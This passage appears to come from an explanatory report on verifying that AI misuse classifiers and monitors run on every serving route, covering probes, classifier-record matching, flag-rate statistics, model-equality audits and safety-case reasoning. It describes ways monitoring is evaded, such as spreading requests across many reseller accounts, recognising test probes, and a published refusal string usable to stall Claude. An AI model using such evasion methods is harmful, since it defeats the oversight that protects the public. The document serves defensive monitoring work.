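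Suppose a reseller has 200 accounts and sends each request through one of them at random. If a buyer asks forty questions, there is only about a 20% chance that any account receives even three of them, and a monitor that needs ten to recognise the project has almost no chance of doing so. All forty requests still count as covered, because the monitor read them, could act and left a record, but recall falls sharply. This is another reason to report recall for each route and to test it with attacks spread over many accounts.

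Proxy networks leave traces. Their accounts may share payment details or network addresses, or have been created within the same hour. If a reseller changes accounts in the middle of a conversation, the second account has to resend turns that the first one sent. A provider could detect this by comparing digital fingerprints of the opening turns across accounts, without keeping the text for long. The reseller can avoid this kind of detection by keeping each conversation on one account, but then the monitor at least receives whole conversations. Fingerprints would also match falsely when many unrelated customers copy the same instructions from a website, so the provider should compare only text long and unusual enough to be distinctive.

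A reseller may also send buyers' questions to a cheaper model than the one it advertises. This substitution doesn't protect anyone, since the buyer doesn't control when it happens. It also means a provider can't judge its safeguards from a jailbreak reported from an unofficial address until it knows which model answered.

Providers' public figures don't show how large this problem is. On its transparency page, Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day. It received 398,000 appeals in that period and overturned 42,000 bans. The bans were for breaking its usage policy, terms of service or supported-region rules, and Anthropic doesn't say how many were for each. One reseller could be responsible for thousands of the banned accounts.

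Appeals amounted to about 3.5% of bans. The rate might be low because most of the bans were correct, or because many of the accounts were disposable, since a reseller with 200 accounts would sooner open another than appeal the ban of one. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic could publish how many of the banned accounts it had linked to other accounts, how long they had been active, and how many requests they had sent before it closed them.

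## Testing that safeguards run on every route

Any software release can make an entry in a company's route inventory wrong, and three kinds of test can show whether the entries are still right. The company can send probes, which are test requests that the classifier should flag, through every route on a schedule. Probes work even on a route that nobody else is using. The company can also check that every request it served has a matching record from the classifier. This covers real traffic, but only where the company can see the logs. Finally, it can compare how often the classifier flags requests on different routes, though these rates are the hardest of the three results to interpret, despite being the easiest to collect.

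### A question about an invented mineral

A harmful question is a poor test of whether a route's classifier is running, because the model may refuse it even when the classifier is off. For some of its experiments, *0%, 45%, or 99%* used open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), so that no hidden vendor filter could explain a refusal. A company testing a cloud platform usually can't rule out such filters, since the host may run its own.

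A harmless probe avoids the first problem and most of the second. Suppose the company trains its classifier to flag any question about velquorite, a made-up mineral. Neither the model nor a cloud company's filter should block such a question, so if the request is blocked, the classifier ran on it and could block it. If the model answers, something is wrong on that route.

The company can also put the word in different places, such as a photograph of a handwritten note, a spoken question, page 40 of an uploaded file or a web page that a search tool returns. Each version tests whether the classifier reads that kind of input.

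A blocked velquorite question doesn't show that the classifier would recognise a question about growing a virus, because a faulty update could damage one ability and leave the other intact. The company still has to measure recall with realistic harmful questions, but only once for each version of the classifier. It can then use the simpler velquorite questions to check where that version is running.

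Anthropic used to publish a string that made Claude refuse. An older copy of its documentation told developers to send the string as a prompt to test how their app handled a refusal. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, reports that anyone who could get the string into a support ticket, a document or a tool's output could make Claude stop answering until someone removed it from the conversation. Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, according to Frichette.

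A company should therefore keep its probe word secret and change it often. A simple text match could also catch an exact string before it reaches the classifier, and a blocked request would then show only that refusals reach the customer. Questions about velquorite in many different wordings are a better test of the classifier itself.

### Reading the result

A program that sends probes has to tell a classifier's block from other failures. Claude's API returns an error for an invalid request and normally uses the stop reason "refusal" for a classifier's block. However, Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* says the model's own refusals also arrive with that stop reason, and tells developers to check a separate category field, which names the classifier that acted, such as "cyber" or "bio". That field can also be empty when a block fits no named category, so Anthropic should give its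 probes their own category.

The same program can read results from at least one other host. A sample response in AWS's documentation shows Amazon Bedrock returning the same stop reason and category for Claude Fable 5.

Probes should run with automatic fallback switched off. If a safeguard blocks a probe and a second model then answers it, a program that checks only the final text will wrongly record that the safeguard failed. Inspect, an evaluation tool from the UK government's AISI, reports a classifier's refusal only if no fallback is set or every fallback model also declines.

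Fallback can also reduce 300 identical probes sent within an hour to a single test. For about an hour after a fallback, Anthropic recognises the conversation by a digital fingerprint of its opening text, so an identical probe with fallback on may go straight to the other model and never reach the classifier being tested.

### How many probes

Suppose a classifier fails to act on a fraction p of the requests on a route, at random. The chance that n independent probes all come back blocked is (1 − p)^n. If 300 probes succeed, the largest p that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is:

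1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

If none of 300 probes fails, the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. When no probe fails, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of probes, so it is about 0.1% for 3,000 probes and about 10% for 30. A single failure in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, but the company should then look for the cause, since a working classifier should catch every probe.

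The same formula gives the number of probes, n, needed to notice a fault that affects a share p of requests. For a 95% chance of at least one failed probe, n has to be at least ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p). A fault that affects 16% of requests takes 18 probes, and one that affects 0.8% takes 373. Both percentages come from a real incident.

### Three serving bugs in 2025

In August and early September 2025, three bugs made some of Claude's answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the bugs and doesn't mention any effect on safeguards. But classifiers depend on the same kind of servers and routing software, so similar faults could affect them.

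The largest bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers Anthropic had set up for a new version with a much longer memory. It began on 5 August and affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic over its servers made it much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. The bug affected a far smaller share of requests on the cloud platforms.

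| Route and period | Share of Sonnet 4 requests affected | Probes for a 95% chance of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Worst hour, 31 August | 16% | 18 |
| From 5 August | 0.8% | 373 |
| Amazon Bedrock, at its peak | 0.18% | 1,663 |
| Google Cloud's Vertex AI | Under 0.0004% | At least 749,000 |

The last column assumes that every affected probe would reveal the fault. The other two bugs did not affect the cloud platforms. One made Claude produce stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and the other sometimes removed the most likely next word from consideration. Anthropic found that this last bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as which operations had run just before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A tester who stopped after one successful probe on each route would have missed these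 bugs.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open its investigation until late in the month. Its evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Testing a classifier with a probe is easier, because the request is either blocked or not. Anthropic concluded that it should run its quality evaluations continuously on the systems customers actually use, and safeguards should be tested in the same way.

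The bugs also break an assumption in the formula. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so once the wrong server had handled a request, it was likely to handle the follow-ups. As a result, some users were affected much more than others. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

Suppose 0.8% of conversations land on a faulty server, and all probes in a conversation go to the same server. A tester who sends 373 probes in one conversation has a 0.8% chance of finding the fault. With 19 conversations of 20 probes each, the chance is about 14%. A 95% chance requires 373 separate conversations, and extra probes within each one add almost nothing.

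Each probe should open a new conversation. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the sticky routing followed the conversation or the account, so it makes sense to use several accounts too. Varying the prompts' length and region of origin also helps, since the misrouting sent short requests to the wrong servers.

### Seventy-two cells

A company with six endpoints, three retention settings and four hosts has 6 × 3 × 4 = 72 combinations, or cells, to test. At 300 probes per cell, it needs 21,600 probes.

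One probe every four seconds for a day isn't much traffic for a company testing its own routes. It is more of a burden for an outside auditor, who has to pay for the requests and stay within rate limits. The number of probes grows quickly if the company tests several models and kinds of input.

To claim that none of the 72 cells has a failure rate above 1%, the company would need more than 300 probes per cell. With 300, a fault of that size has a 5% chance of going undetected in any one cell, and those chances add up across 72 cells. For 95% confidence in all the cells at once, the company would need about 724 probes per cell, or 52,128 in total.

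Testing shared components is usually the best way to reduce the work. If all the endpoints on a host call the same classifier, the company can test that classifier thoroughly once per host. At 300 probes for each of the four hosts, that takes 1,200. Each cell then needs only enough probes to show that it is connected to the classifier. At 18 per cell, this adds 1,296, for a total of 2,496, or about 12% of the full grid.

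This shortcut works only if the cells really share the component, and the August update to Fable 5's biology classifier showed that versions can differ between hosts. The company should therefore have the classifier write its version into every record, and check that the versions match before treating two cells as one. The shortcut also makes small faults easy to miss, because eighteen probes find a fault that affects 0.8% of a cell only about 13% of the time.

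Another approach, which software testers call **pairwise testing**, is to choose cells so that every endpoint appears with every host, and every retention setting appears with every endpoint and every host. For this grid, 24 cells are enough, or 7,200 probes. They will reveal a fault that depends on one or two settings, such as batch jobs on a particular cloud, but could miss one that occurs only for batch jobs on that cloud under ZDR, because that combination may be among the 48 cells left out.

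The largest savings over a year come from retesting after changes. If engineers change the batch code on one host, the change affects only three cells, one for each retention setting. If a host installs a new classifier, the company can send 300 probes to the classifier and 18 to each of the host's 18 cells, a total of 624 probes.

People are bad at guessing which changes matter. When complaints about Claude jumped on 29 August 2025, Anthropic did not immediately connect them to that day's load balancing change, because it looked routine. It would be safer to have every release trigger the probes automatically, and to run the whole grid once a month to catch changes that nobody recorded.

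A company that tests only at three every morning could miss a fault that is worst in the afternoon. Running 18 probes an hour in each cell would give a 95% chance of noticing, within the hour, a fault that affects 16% of requests. That adds up to 432 probes a day in each cell, enough to notice a fault that affects 0.8% of requests within a day. The whole grid would need 31,104 probes a day.

### Matching requests to classifier records

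Record matching checks every request on a route, whereas probes only sample it. The server that runs the model gives each answer an identifier. The classifier writes the same identifier into its log, along with its verdict, its version and the action it took. A program then looks for answers that have no classifier record. This can raise an alarm within minutes and point to the individual request, while the token counts described earlier give only a monthly total.

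In an invented example, a route serves 1,000,000 answers in an hour and the classifier's log has records for 999,200 of them. Of the 800 answers without records, 600 get them within ten minutes because the log was running late. Another 150 belong to conversations that had already fallen back to a second model, so the program should have looked for that model's classifier instead. The last 50 are all the answers served that hour by one server, whose connection to the classifier is broken.

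Those 50 answers are 0.005% of the traffic, and it would have taken about 60,000 probes to find the fault. Record matching checks all the traffic, so it finds the fault without statistics. It also works for customers with zero-retention contracts.

Like the token count, the identifiers have to come from the inference server. Otherwise, a request that skipped the classifier would not show up as missing. For the same reason, no single setting should turn off both the classifier and the record of the request, as the flag on the contractor platforms did.

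A record that the classifier ran doesn't show whether it read the right content or was in log-only mode. Comparing how many tokens the classifier and the model each read would catch some of these cases. If the model read 12,000 tokens and the classifier read 400, the classifier probably skipped an attached file.

Probes and records are more useful together, because the combination usually points to the cause.

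| Probe | Classifier record | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Flagged | The safeguard works |
| Blocked | None | Something else blocked it, or logging has failed |
| Answered | Flagged | The classifier is in log-only mode, or its block doesn't reach the user |
| Answered | Not flagged | The classifier couldn't read the input, or an old version is running |
| Answered | None | The classifier didn't run |

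The request in the second row counts as uncovered under the definition used here, even though the user was blocked. This case is easy to overlook because nothing seems wrong.

Customers can do a smaller version of this. Anthropic advises developers to log one event for every refusal and another for every answer from a fallback model, and to set an alarm on the gap between the two counts. This checks that the developer's retries are working, but it can't reveal a classifier that never ran, because there would be no refusal to log.

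### Comparing flag rates

A company can also compare the share of requests that its classifier flags on each route. If the rate is 0.5% on the standard API and 0.2% on a cloud platform, the classifier on the cloud platform may be missing requests, or the platform's customers may ask different questions.

Suppose the classifier, when it works, flags 0.1% of requests from software firms and 2% of requests from biology laboratories, and nearly all the flagged requests are harmless. The table shows three invented routes.

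| Route | Traffic from software firms | Traffic from laboratories | Classifier runs on | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard API | 80% | 20% | All requests | 0.48% |
| Cloud platform A | 95% | 5% | All requests | 0.20% |
| Cloud platform B | 60% | 40% | Half of requests | 0.43% |

Platform A works properly despite looking broken, and platform B looks fine even though its classifier misses half the traffic. More data wouldn't help. With a million requests on each route, the difference between the API and platform A would be far too large to be chance, but the company still couldn't learn anything about the classifier from it.

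The company can do better by comparing customers of the same type. Among software firms, the rate is 0.05% on platform B and 0.1% on the API, and among laboratories it is 1% and 2% respectively. Comparing one customer's rates on both routes, if it uses them for similar work, is better still. But customer type won't capture every difference. For example, a laboratory might keep its most sensitive projects on one cloud.

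Comparing a route with its own past avoids much of this, because most customers stay the same from one day to the next. A sudden drop in flags deserves attention, but the company has to know which version of the classifier was running to interpret it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explained that the retrained classifier would trigger on many fewer harmless biology questions than the launch version, so a fall in flags after that change was a sign that the update had worked. If the cloud platforms still had the old version, their higher flag rates would not have meant that they were better protected.

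The cleanest comparison is between groups of servers on a single route. If the company assigns new conversations to servers at random, differences between customers can't explain a difference in flag rates. At a flag rate of 0.1%, a group that handles a million requests should produce about 1,000 flags, give or take 63. If its classifier skipped 16% of requests, the count would fall to about 840, well outside that range. If it skipped 0.8%, the count would fall by eight, and no one would notice. The group would need to handle more than 60 million requests for a 0.8% drop to stand out.

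Even these figures are optimistic, because flags come in clusters. One security firm may trigger hundreds in an afternoon, so counting accounts with at least one flag is better than counting flags.

A flag count of zero is much easier to interpret when a route has handled many requests. If a route normally produces one flag per thousand requests, 3,000 requests with none would happen by chance only about 5% of the time. Even at one flag per million, Anthropic's contractor platforms would have produced about 133 flags during the gap. A report listing every route with no flags in the past month would be easy to write and worth reading first each Monday.

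### Does another route serve the same model?

For several years, researchers have worked on the related problem of how a customer can check that an API serves the model it advertises. A host may run a compressed version to save money, or a reseller may substitute a cheaper model, and the customer sees only the answers.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a comparison of two samples of text. The tester picks about 25 prompts and collects ten answers to each from the API and ten from a trusted copy of the model. Answers vary from one request to the next, so the test compares whole collections. Roughly, it calculates:

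distance = (average similarity within the API's answers) + (average similarity within the trusted answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

If both groups come from the same model, two answers from different groups will be about as similar as two answers from the same group, and the distance will be near zero. The version of the test that worked best measures similarity by counting the positions at which two answers have the same token. To check whether a distance could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and count how often the shuffled groups are at least as far apart as the real ones.

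In simulations, this test detected changes such as compression and watermarking with a median success rate of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even after a single pass through them. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 gave answers that differed from the published model's.

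Later tests address providers that substitute another model for only some requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) was designed to hold up better against this. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) asks about obscure facts near the limit of a model's knowledge, where each model makes its own repeatable mistakes. In simulations, it caught 95% of cases in which as few as 15% of requests went to another model. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints. *AgentProv* (2026) instead compares which of several equivalent tools a model picks, and suggests using the developer's own API as the trusted copy for audits of resellers.

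These tests don't show whether safeguards are running. Their prompts are mostly ordinary, such as continuing a Wikipedia paragraph, and a classifier does nothing on ordinary prompts. Two routes serving the same model would give the same answers and pass, even if only one had a bioweapon classifier.

Testing whether a route serves the same model helps check the safeguards trained into that model. Routes that serve the same weights should have the same trained refusals, and a difference may mean that one serves a fine-tuned copy with weaker refusals. But a pass is weak evidence that the weights match. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which used Gao and colleagues' test on unofficial resellers, warns that a pass doesn't certify faithful serving, because the test covers only the prompts sampled.

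Anthropic's regular comparison of what its platforms block applies the same idea to safeguards. Choosing prompts close to the classifier's threshold makes such a comparison more sensitive. These prompts can reveal a loose threshold, which velquorite can't do because a classifier with a loose threshold would still flag an obvious probe. In the earlier example, a classifier blocks 95% of harmful test questions on most routes but only 60% on a cloud platform. If the company sends the same 22 questions through both routes, it will detect the difference about four times in five. Detecting a smaller gap takes many more questions, and the count must exclude the model's own refusals.

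### When test traffic gets special treatment

A probe is only informative if the system handles it like any other request. A dishonest reseller might recognise a known probe and answer it with more care than usual. A company testing its own routes has no reason to cheat, but it can treat its probes differently by accident. Its test accounts may sit on an internal network or have settings that no customer has, or its engineers may have exempted those accounts from rate limits through a rule that also changes how the servers process requests from them.

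Probes should look like ordinary traffic. The company should open and pay for accounts as a customer would, and send probes alongside normal requests. To test contractors' access, it should use a contractor's account on the vendor's platform. It should keep changing the probes' wording so that a stored answer or simple filter can't pass the test in place of the classifier.

A tester who uses an ordinary account may have it closed. An account that sends 300 flagged requests looks like an attacker's, and OpenAI, which suspends customers for repeated high-risk requests, would probably suspend a tester too. An outside auditor may also need permission under the provider's terms before trying to trigger its safeguards. But providers tend to give approved testers a special route, as Anthropic does for its bug-bounty hackers.

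One compromise is to exempt the auditor's accounts only from enforcement. The enforcement team would have a list of these accounts and would not close them, while the servers and classifiers would treat them like any others. The auditor could then test every step before enforcement. To test enforcement itself, the company could leave one of the auditor's accounts on each route off the list and measure how long it stays open.

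Testing a cross-request monitor takes more planning, because one flagged request doesn't show that the monitor works. The company could divide a harmless secret phrase into ten parts and send each in a separate conversation, so that only a monitor that combines them would find the phrase. Each set of ten requests counts as one test. Eighteen tests, or 180 requests, would be enough to notice a monitor that fails 16% of the time.

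For customers who hold their own logs, the alert from such a test may reach only the customer's security team, so the developer would need the customer to confirm that it arrived. A provider can test the ZDR setting in general by opening its own ZDR account and probing it. But it can't read what a particular customer's users receive, and that customer may have an exemption, an unusual project setting or an old endpoint that the test account lacks.

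The customer would have to send the probe and check the result, but it wouldn't have to show the provider any conversations, because each response carries an identifier. If a response answered the velquorite question when the safeguard should have blocked it, the customer could report the identifier, and the provider could look it up in its classifier records.

On Amazon Bedrock, only Amazon can match Anthropic's probes to classifier records, because Amazon holds the logs. A developer that wants record matching on a cloud platform has to get the host to run it and report how many requests had no match.

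## Using coverage figures in a safety case

Coverage figures can't show that a model is safe from misuse, because a useless classifier could run on every request. In a safety case, they support particular premises, and each premise needs its own figure.

### Four premises

Suppose a company claims that someone with basic scientific training won't get serious help with a bioweapon from its model. The table lists the premises behind that claim, the best evidence for each, and the findings that would undermine the claim (safety engineers call these defeaters).

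| Premise | Figure that supports it | Finding that defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards make misuse hard enough where the company tested them | Hours that skilled attackers needed; share of harmful questions blocked | A cheap universal jailbreak, or a weaker classifier in use than in the tests |
| The same safeguards run on every route the attacker can reach | Lowest coverage among those routes | One reachable route without them |
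| Only vetted users have exemptions | Share of exempt traffic that matches a named approval | An exempt account nobody approved, or vetting that the attacker could pass |
| The company finds and closes gaps before they matter | Longest time that a gap stayed open | A gap that lasted longer than an attack takes |

All four have to be true. If a company is 90% sure of each, and its doubts about them are independent, it should be only about 66% sure that they all hold. The table omits the share of total traffic covered because an attacker needs only one uncovered route.

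Anthropic's contractor-platform gap combined a missing classifier, weak vetting and an eleven-month delay, so it invalidated every premise of the safety case except the one about how hard the safeguards are to beat. Anthropic's classifier tests were as good as before, but they no longer supported the safety case's conclusion.

The premise about exemptions must also cover outside testers. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of best practices. A company that relies on such promises should record which partners have made them and who checks that they are kept.

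### What the published templates assume

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) works through the whole argument for an imaginary developer. It covers the safeguards on an AI assistant's API and counts only misuse attempts that take more than two weeks, made by novices with less than $30,000.

In their method, a red team tries to get answers to a set of harmful requests while the developer records how long it takes. Suppose an attacker needs r answers and could use Q of them a day. Without safeguards, the work takes r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days of looking for ways around them, so the same progress takes:

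r/Q + E(r)

Experts then estimate how many people would keep going for that long, and how likely they would be to succeed.

Coverage affects E(r). If an attacker needs 100 answers at five a day, and beating the classifier takes 60 days, the project takes 80 days. But if they can get a contractor's job in ten days and use the model there with the classifier off, the project takes 30 days. E(r) should therefore be the delay on the easiest route. The developer can't measure that delay by attacking the classifier on a different route.

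Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, with a second red team that looks for ways to open new accounts. A developer could similarly pay people to look for any way of reaching the model without its classifiers, including applying for work with its vendors, and record how long they take.

One of the two claims in the example that depend on coverage is that the tested safeguards are a conservative stand-in for those in use. The evidence is that the two sets of safeguards differ only in how often the developer patches newly found jailbreaks. An imaginary developer can assert this without proof, but a real one would have to show it with an inventory, probes and classifier records from each route.

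The other claim is that the safeguards will stay in place. Clymer and colleagues support it with the developer's procedures and a judgement that nobody outside the company is likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. But on the contractor platforms, a setting from Anthropic itself removed the safeguards. A developer should therefore also show what stops its own staff from switching a safeguard off by accident. Anthropic said in August that it was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

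AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve and against whom, lists the safeguards it plans to use in the deployed system, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and decides whether all this is enough. The list should include "maintenance safeguards", which keep the others effective over time. Probes and record matching would fit in this category.

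AISI's outline doesn't include a separate step for listing routes, so a developer could follow it while treating "the deployed system" as one thing. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI's post about the Clymer paper, describes safety cases as arguments that specific systems are safe in given deployment contexts. The simplest fix is to list those contexts as routes and provide evidence for each one.

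### Sizing a gap

When a company finds a gap, it needs a rough idea of how much risk the gap added. Five facts matter most, and they fit into one formula:

added risk = N × T × a × u × (1 − d)

N is the number of people with access and T is the length of the gap in years. The share of those people who would start a serious attempt each year is a, which depends on how well they were vetted and on whether attackers would seek out the route. The unfiltered model raises an attempt's chance of success by u, which is higher when people can write their own prompts and hold long conversations. If a later search found no attempts, d is the chance that it would have found one had there been one. Without records, d is zero.

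For the contractor platforms, N was about 50,000 and T was eleven-twelfths of a year, which gives roughly 46,000 person-years. The other inputs are guesses, including the one-percentage-point increase in the chance of success from unfiltered help. The table compares ordinary workers with a workforce that a few attackers have joined on purpose.

| | One attempt per million people a year | Twenty attempts per million people a year |
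|---|---|---|
| Expected attempts | 0.046 | 0.92 |
| Added chance of a successful attack, no search | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 110 |
| After a search that would find 20% of attempts | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 140 |
| After a search that would find 80% of attempts | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 550 |

The results after a search differ by a factor of 80, so the formula can't establish how dangerous the gap was. But it does show which measurements would be useful. For example, if testing the search with planted conversations put d at 80% instead of 20%, the estimate would fall by three-quarters.

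The value of u is the hardest to settle. Anthropic was reassured that most of the conversations were short. thezvi agrees that extended help is probably more dangerous, but argues that an attacker may be stuck on only one or two problems, which a single exchange could solve. Clymer and colleagues likewise warn that their kind of safety case is difficult to make when a small number of requests can cause significant harm. For a cyberattack, a gap of a few hours might therefore deserve the same attention as a month without a biological classifier.

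### The revised February rating

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". This category covers individuals or small groups with limited resources who use a model to get weapons of a known kind. In August, after finding the contractor gap, Anthropic changed its assessment of the February risk to low. (It also raised its rating for misaligned models from very low to low, but it attributed that change to incidents during cybersecurity tests.)

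It's hard to tell how large the revision was because, as thezvi notes, the ratings don't seem to have strict definitions. Clymer and colleagues would have the developer define each level numerically before arguing about it. If "very low" meant less than a 1 in 10,000 chance a year, most of the estimates in the table above would be enough to change the rating.

The gap in coverage on the contractor platforms probably did little harm. Few people want to build such weapons, most would fail even with help, and the review found no clearly concerning misuse. One might therefore object that Anthropic was too hard on itself.

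It is still a poor reason to leave the rating alone, because a rating describes the chance of harm, and even a 1 in 550 chance can be unacceptable. Anthropic, as quoted by thezvi, estimates that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. Even at $100 billion per percentage point, a 1 in 11,000 chance of such an event would mean nearly $1 billion in expected damage.

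A single gap that lasted eleven months is also a reason to expect other undiscovered gaps, as Anthropic acknowledged. The average number of gaps open at any time is the number created each year multiplied by the average number of years each one lasts. A company that accidentally creates two a year and takes eleven months to find each has, on average, 1.8 open. If monthly tests found each one after about 15 days, the average would be 0.08.

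Anthropic had a similar experience in training. It believed it had removed almost all the errors that exposed a model's private reasoning to the system that scores its answers, then found more. Shortening the time that the next gap stays open matters more than closing a known one.

### When a company finds no misuse

Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), says the company found no malicious activity on Claude Fable or Mythos. This claim appears in the section on cyber operations and shouldn't be read more widely, since the introduction mentions one case of illicit distillation that did involve these models. The introduction also says that the published cases are the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse.

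The report covers December 2025 to August 2026, but Fable 5 was on sale for only about 65 days of that period. In one of the report's cases, criminals used a victim's stolen AI key for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A three-week operation that started on Fable in mid-August could still have been running when the period ended.

How much a claim like this is worth depends on the share of misuse that takes place on monitored routes, c, and the chance that a monitor recognises an operation there, d. If there were n separate operations, the chance of finding none is:

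(1 − c × d)^n

The table gives the largest number of operations that would still leave at least a 5% chance of finding nothing.

| Share of misuse on monitored routes | Monitor recognises half | Monitor recognises a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4 | 28 |
| 50% | 10 | 58 |
| 10% | 58 | 298 |

With good coverage and a good monitor, finding nothing is strong evidence that few operations took place. With 10% coverage and a weak monitor, there could have been nearly 300 operations even though none were found. If every attacker used an unmonitored route, c would be zero and the claim would be uninformative, even if that route carried only 0.1% of traffic.

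For Fable, c was probably fairly high. Anthropic's retention rule was in force for most of the summer, so somebody held the text on every platform. But if Amazon searched the text on Bedrock, Anthropic's claim covers Bedrock only to the extent that Amazon reported its findings to Anthropic.

There is less evidence about d. thezvi reports that in Anthropic's separate monitoring of its staff's use of Claude, a second filtering stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 185 but discarded most of the true alarms in two cases. The threat team may do much better, but Anthropic hasn't published a detection rate for it.

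Even a reliable finding of no misuse could have several explanations. Anthropic credits its safeguards, and Fable's cyber classifiers may well have led attackers to go elsewhere. But attackers were doing serious damage with Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, so they may not have needed a stronger model.

Rep. Casar's office was right to ask which period, models and types of test Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity test runs covered, and whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no incidents beyond the three it had reported. Anthropic could make its threat claim much more useful by adding the number of days covered, the share of traffic it monitored on each platform, and how many planted attacks its monitors caught.

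### What the law requires

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, reports that lawmakers increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies accountable and write them into reporting requirements. A company's legal duty to apply its safeguards to every API endpoint, cloud platform and zero-retention contract may therefore depend largely on whether it committed to this in its framework.

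The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to show compliance with the EU AI Act, probably comes closest to requiring information about routes. Its signatories agree to use safety measures that withstand attacks, taking into account how they release and distribute the model. They must also tell EU officials which versions they offer and how the protections differ. A version is not the same as a route, so a signatory might describe Fable 5 once and leave out that a cloud platform runs an older classifier. An official could still reasonably ask about such differences, since distribution is part of the standard.

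California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, follow it and report critical safety incidents to the state. Those incidents mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a dangerous way. If a classifier was off for eleven months with no known victim, that probably wouldn't count.

The California law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that claimed in early 2026 to have classifiers on all its traffic could plausibly have relied on that exception. A company that hasn't checked would find that harder now, because Anthropic has warned the whole industry with its disclosure. Anthropic addresses SB 53's specific requirements in compliance documents separate from its Risk Reports.

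New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. The bill the legislature first passed in 2025 treated a critical failure of technical controls as a reportable incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, a description that fits the contractor gap well. Later amendments moved the law closer to California's, so a company should check whether the final definition still includes such failures.

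Illinois's audit law, SB 315, could do more for coverage, depending on what the auditors examine. If they only check whether a company follows its framework, the company could easily keep a promise of robust classifiers that doesn't specify where they run. Auditors who had the route inventory and an account on each route could test the coverage themselves. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can already request an outside review of the Risk Reports but had not done so by August.

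### A one-page report

A company could report coverage every month on one page. The top of the page would give the model, the safeguard with its version and threshold, and the attacker the company has in mind. The entries below are for the invented company with five routes, after it found its old test server.

| Line | Example entry | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routes listed, and tested this month | 5 listed, 4 tested | A route untested for 30 days | Test it within three days or close it |
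| Traffic covered, exempt, and neither | 99.4%, 0.5%, 0.1% | "Neither" above its usual level | Trace it route by route within a week |
| Lowest coverage on a route the attacker can reach | 0% (test server) | Below 99% | Block uncovered requests the same day |
| Share of test questions blocked on each route | 95%; 60% on the cloud platform | A difference of more than 10 points | Restore the threshold or count the route as uncovered |
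| Exempt accounts without a named approval | 0 | Any | End the exemption that day and search the account's records |
| Cross-request monitoring | 89.9% | Below the figure in the safety case | Withdraw claims about projects split over many requests |
| Longest gap this year | 19 days | More than 14 days | Estimate the added risk and review the rating |
| Misuse found | None in 30 days; monitors caught 6 of 15 planted attacks | No detection rate available | Don't publish "none found" |

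This company covers 99.4% of its traffic but still has to act on at least four lines. The 14-day limit comes from Clymer and colleagues' assumption that a serious attempt takes more than two weeks. For cyberattacks, the limit would need to be hours.

The company should choose the triggers before it sees the numbers, and name the person who has to act on each one. The company may later be tempted to move the triggers. The Next Web notes that Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic says its models may provide significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for such a change, but the monthly page should show the old trigger next to the new one for a while, so readers can see whether the old one would have fired.

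GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to compare safeguards across models and deployments. It recommends that companies report how often they block harmless prompts and how their safeguards perform on shared benchmarks, broken down by type of biological risk. If companies used those benchmarks for the line on test questions, readers could compare one company's routes with another's.

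The full page would show attackers the weakest route. An auditor or regulator could receive it every month, while the public version left out the names of open gaps. After closing a gap, the company could publish how long it had lasted and how many people had access, as Anthropic did in August.
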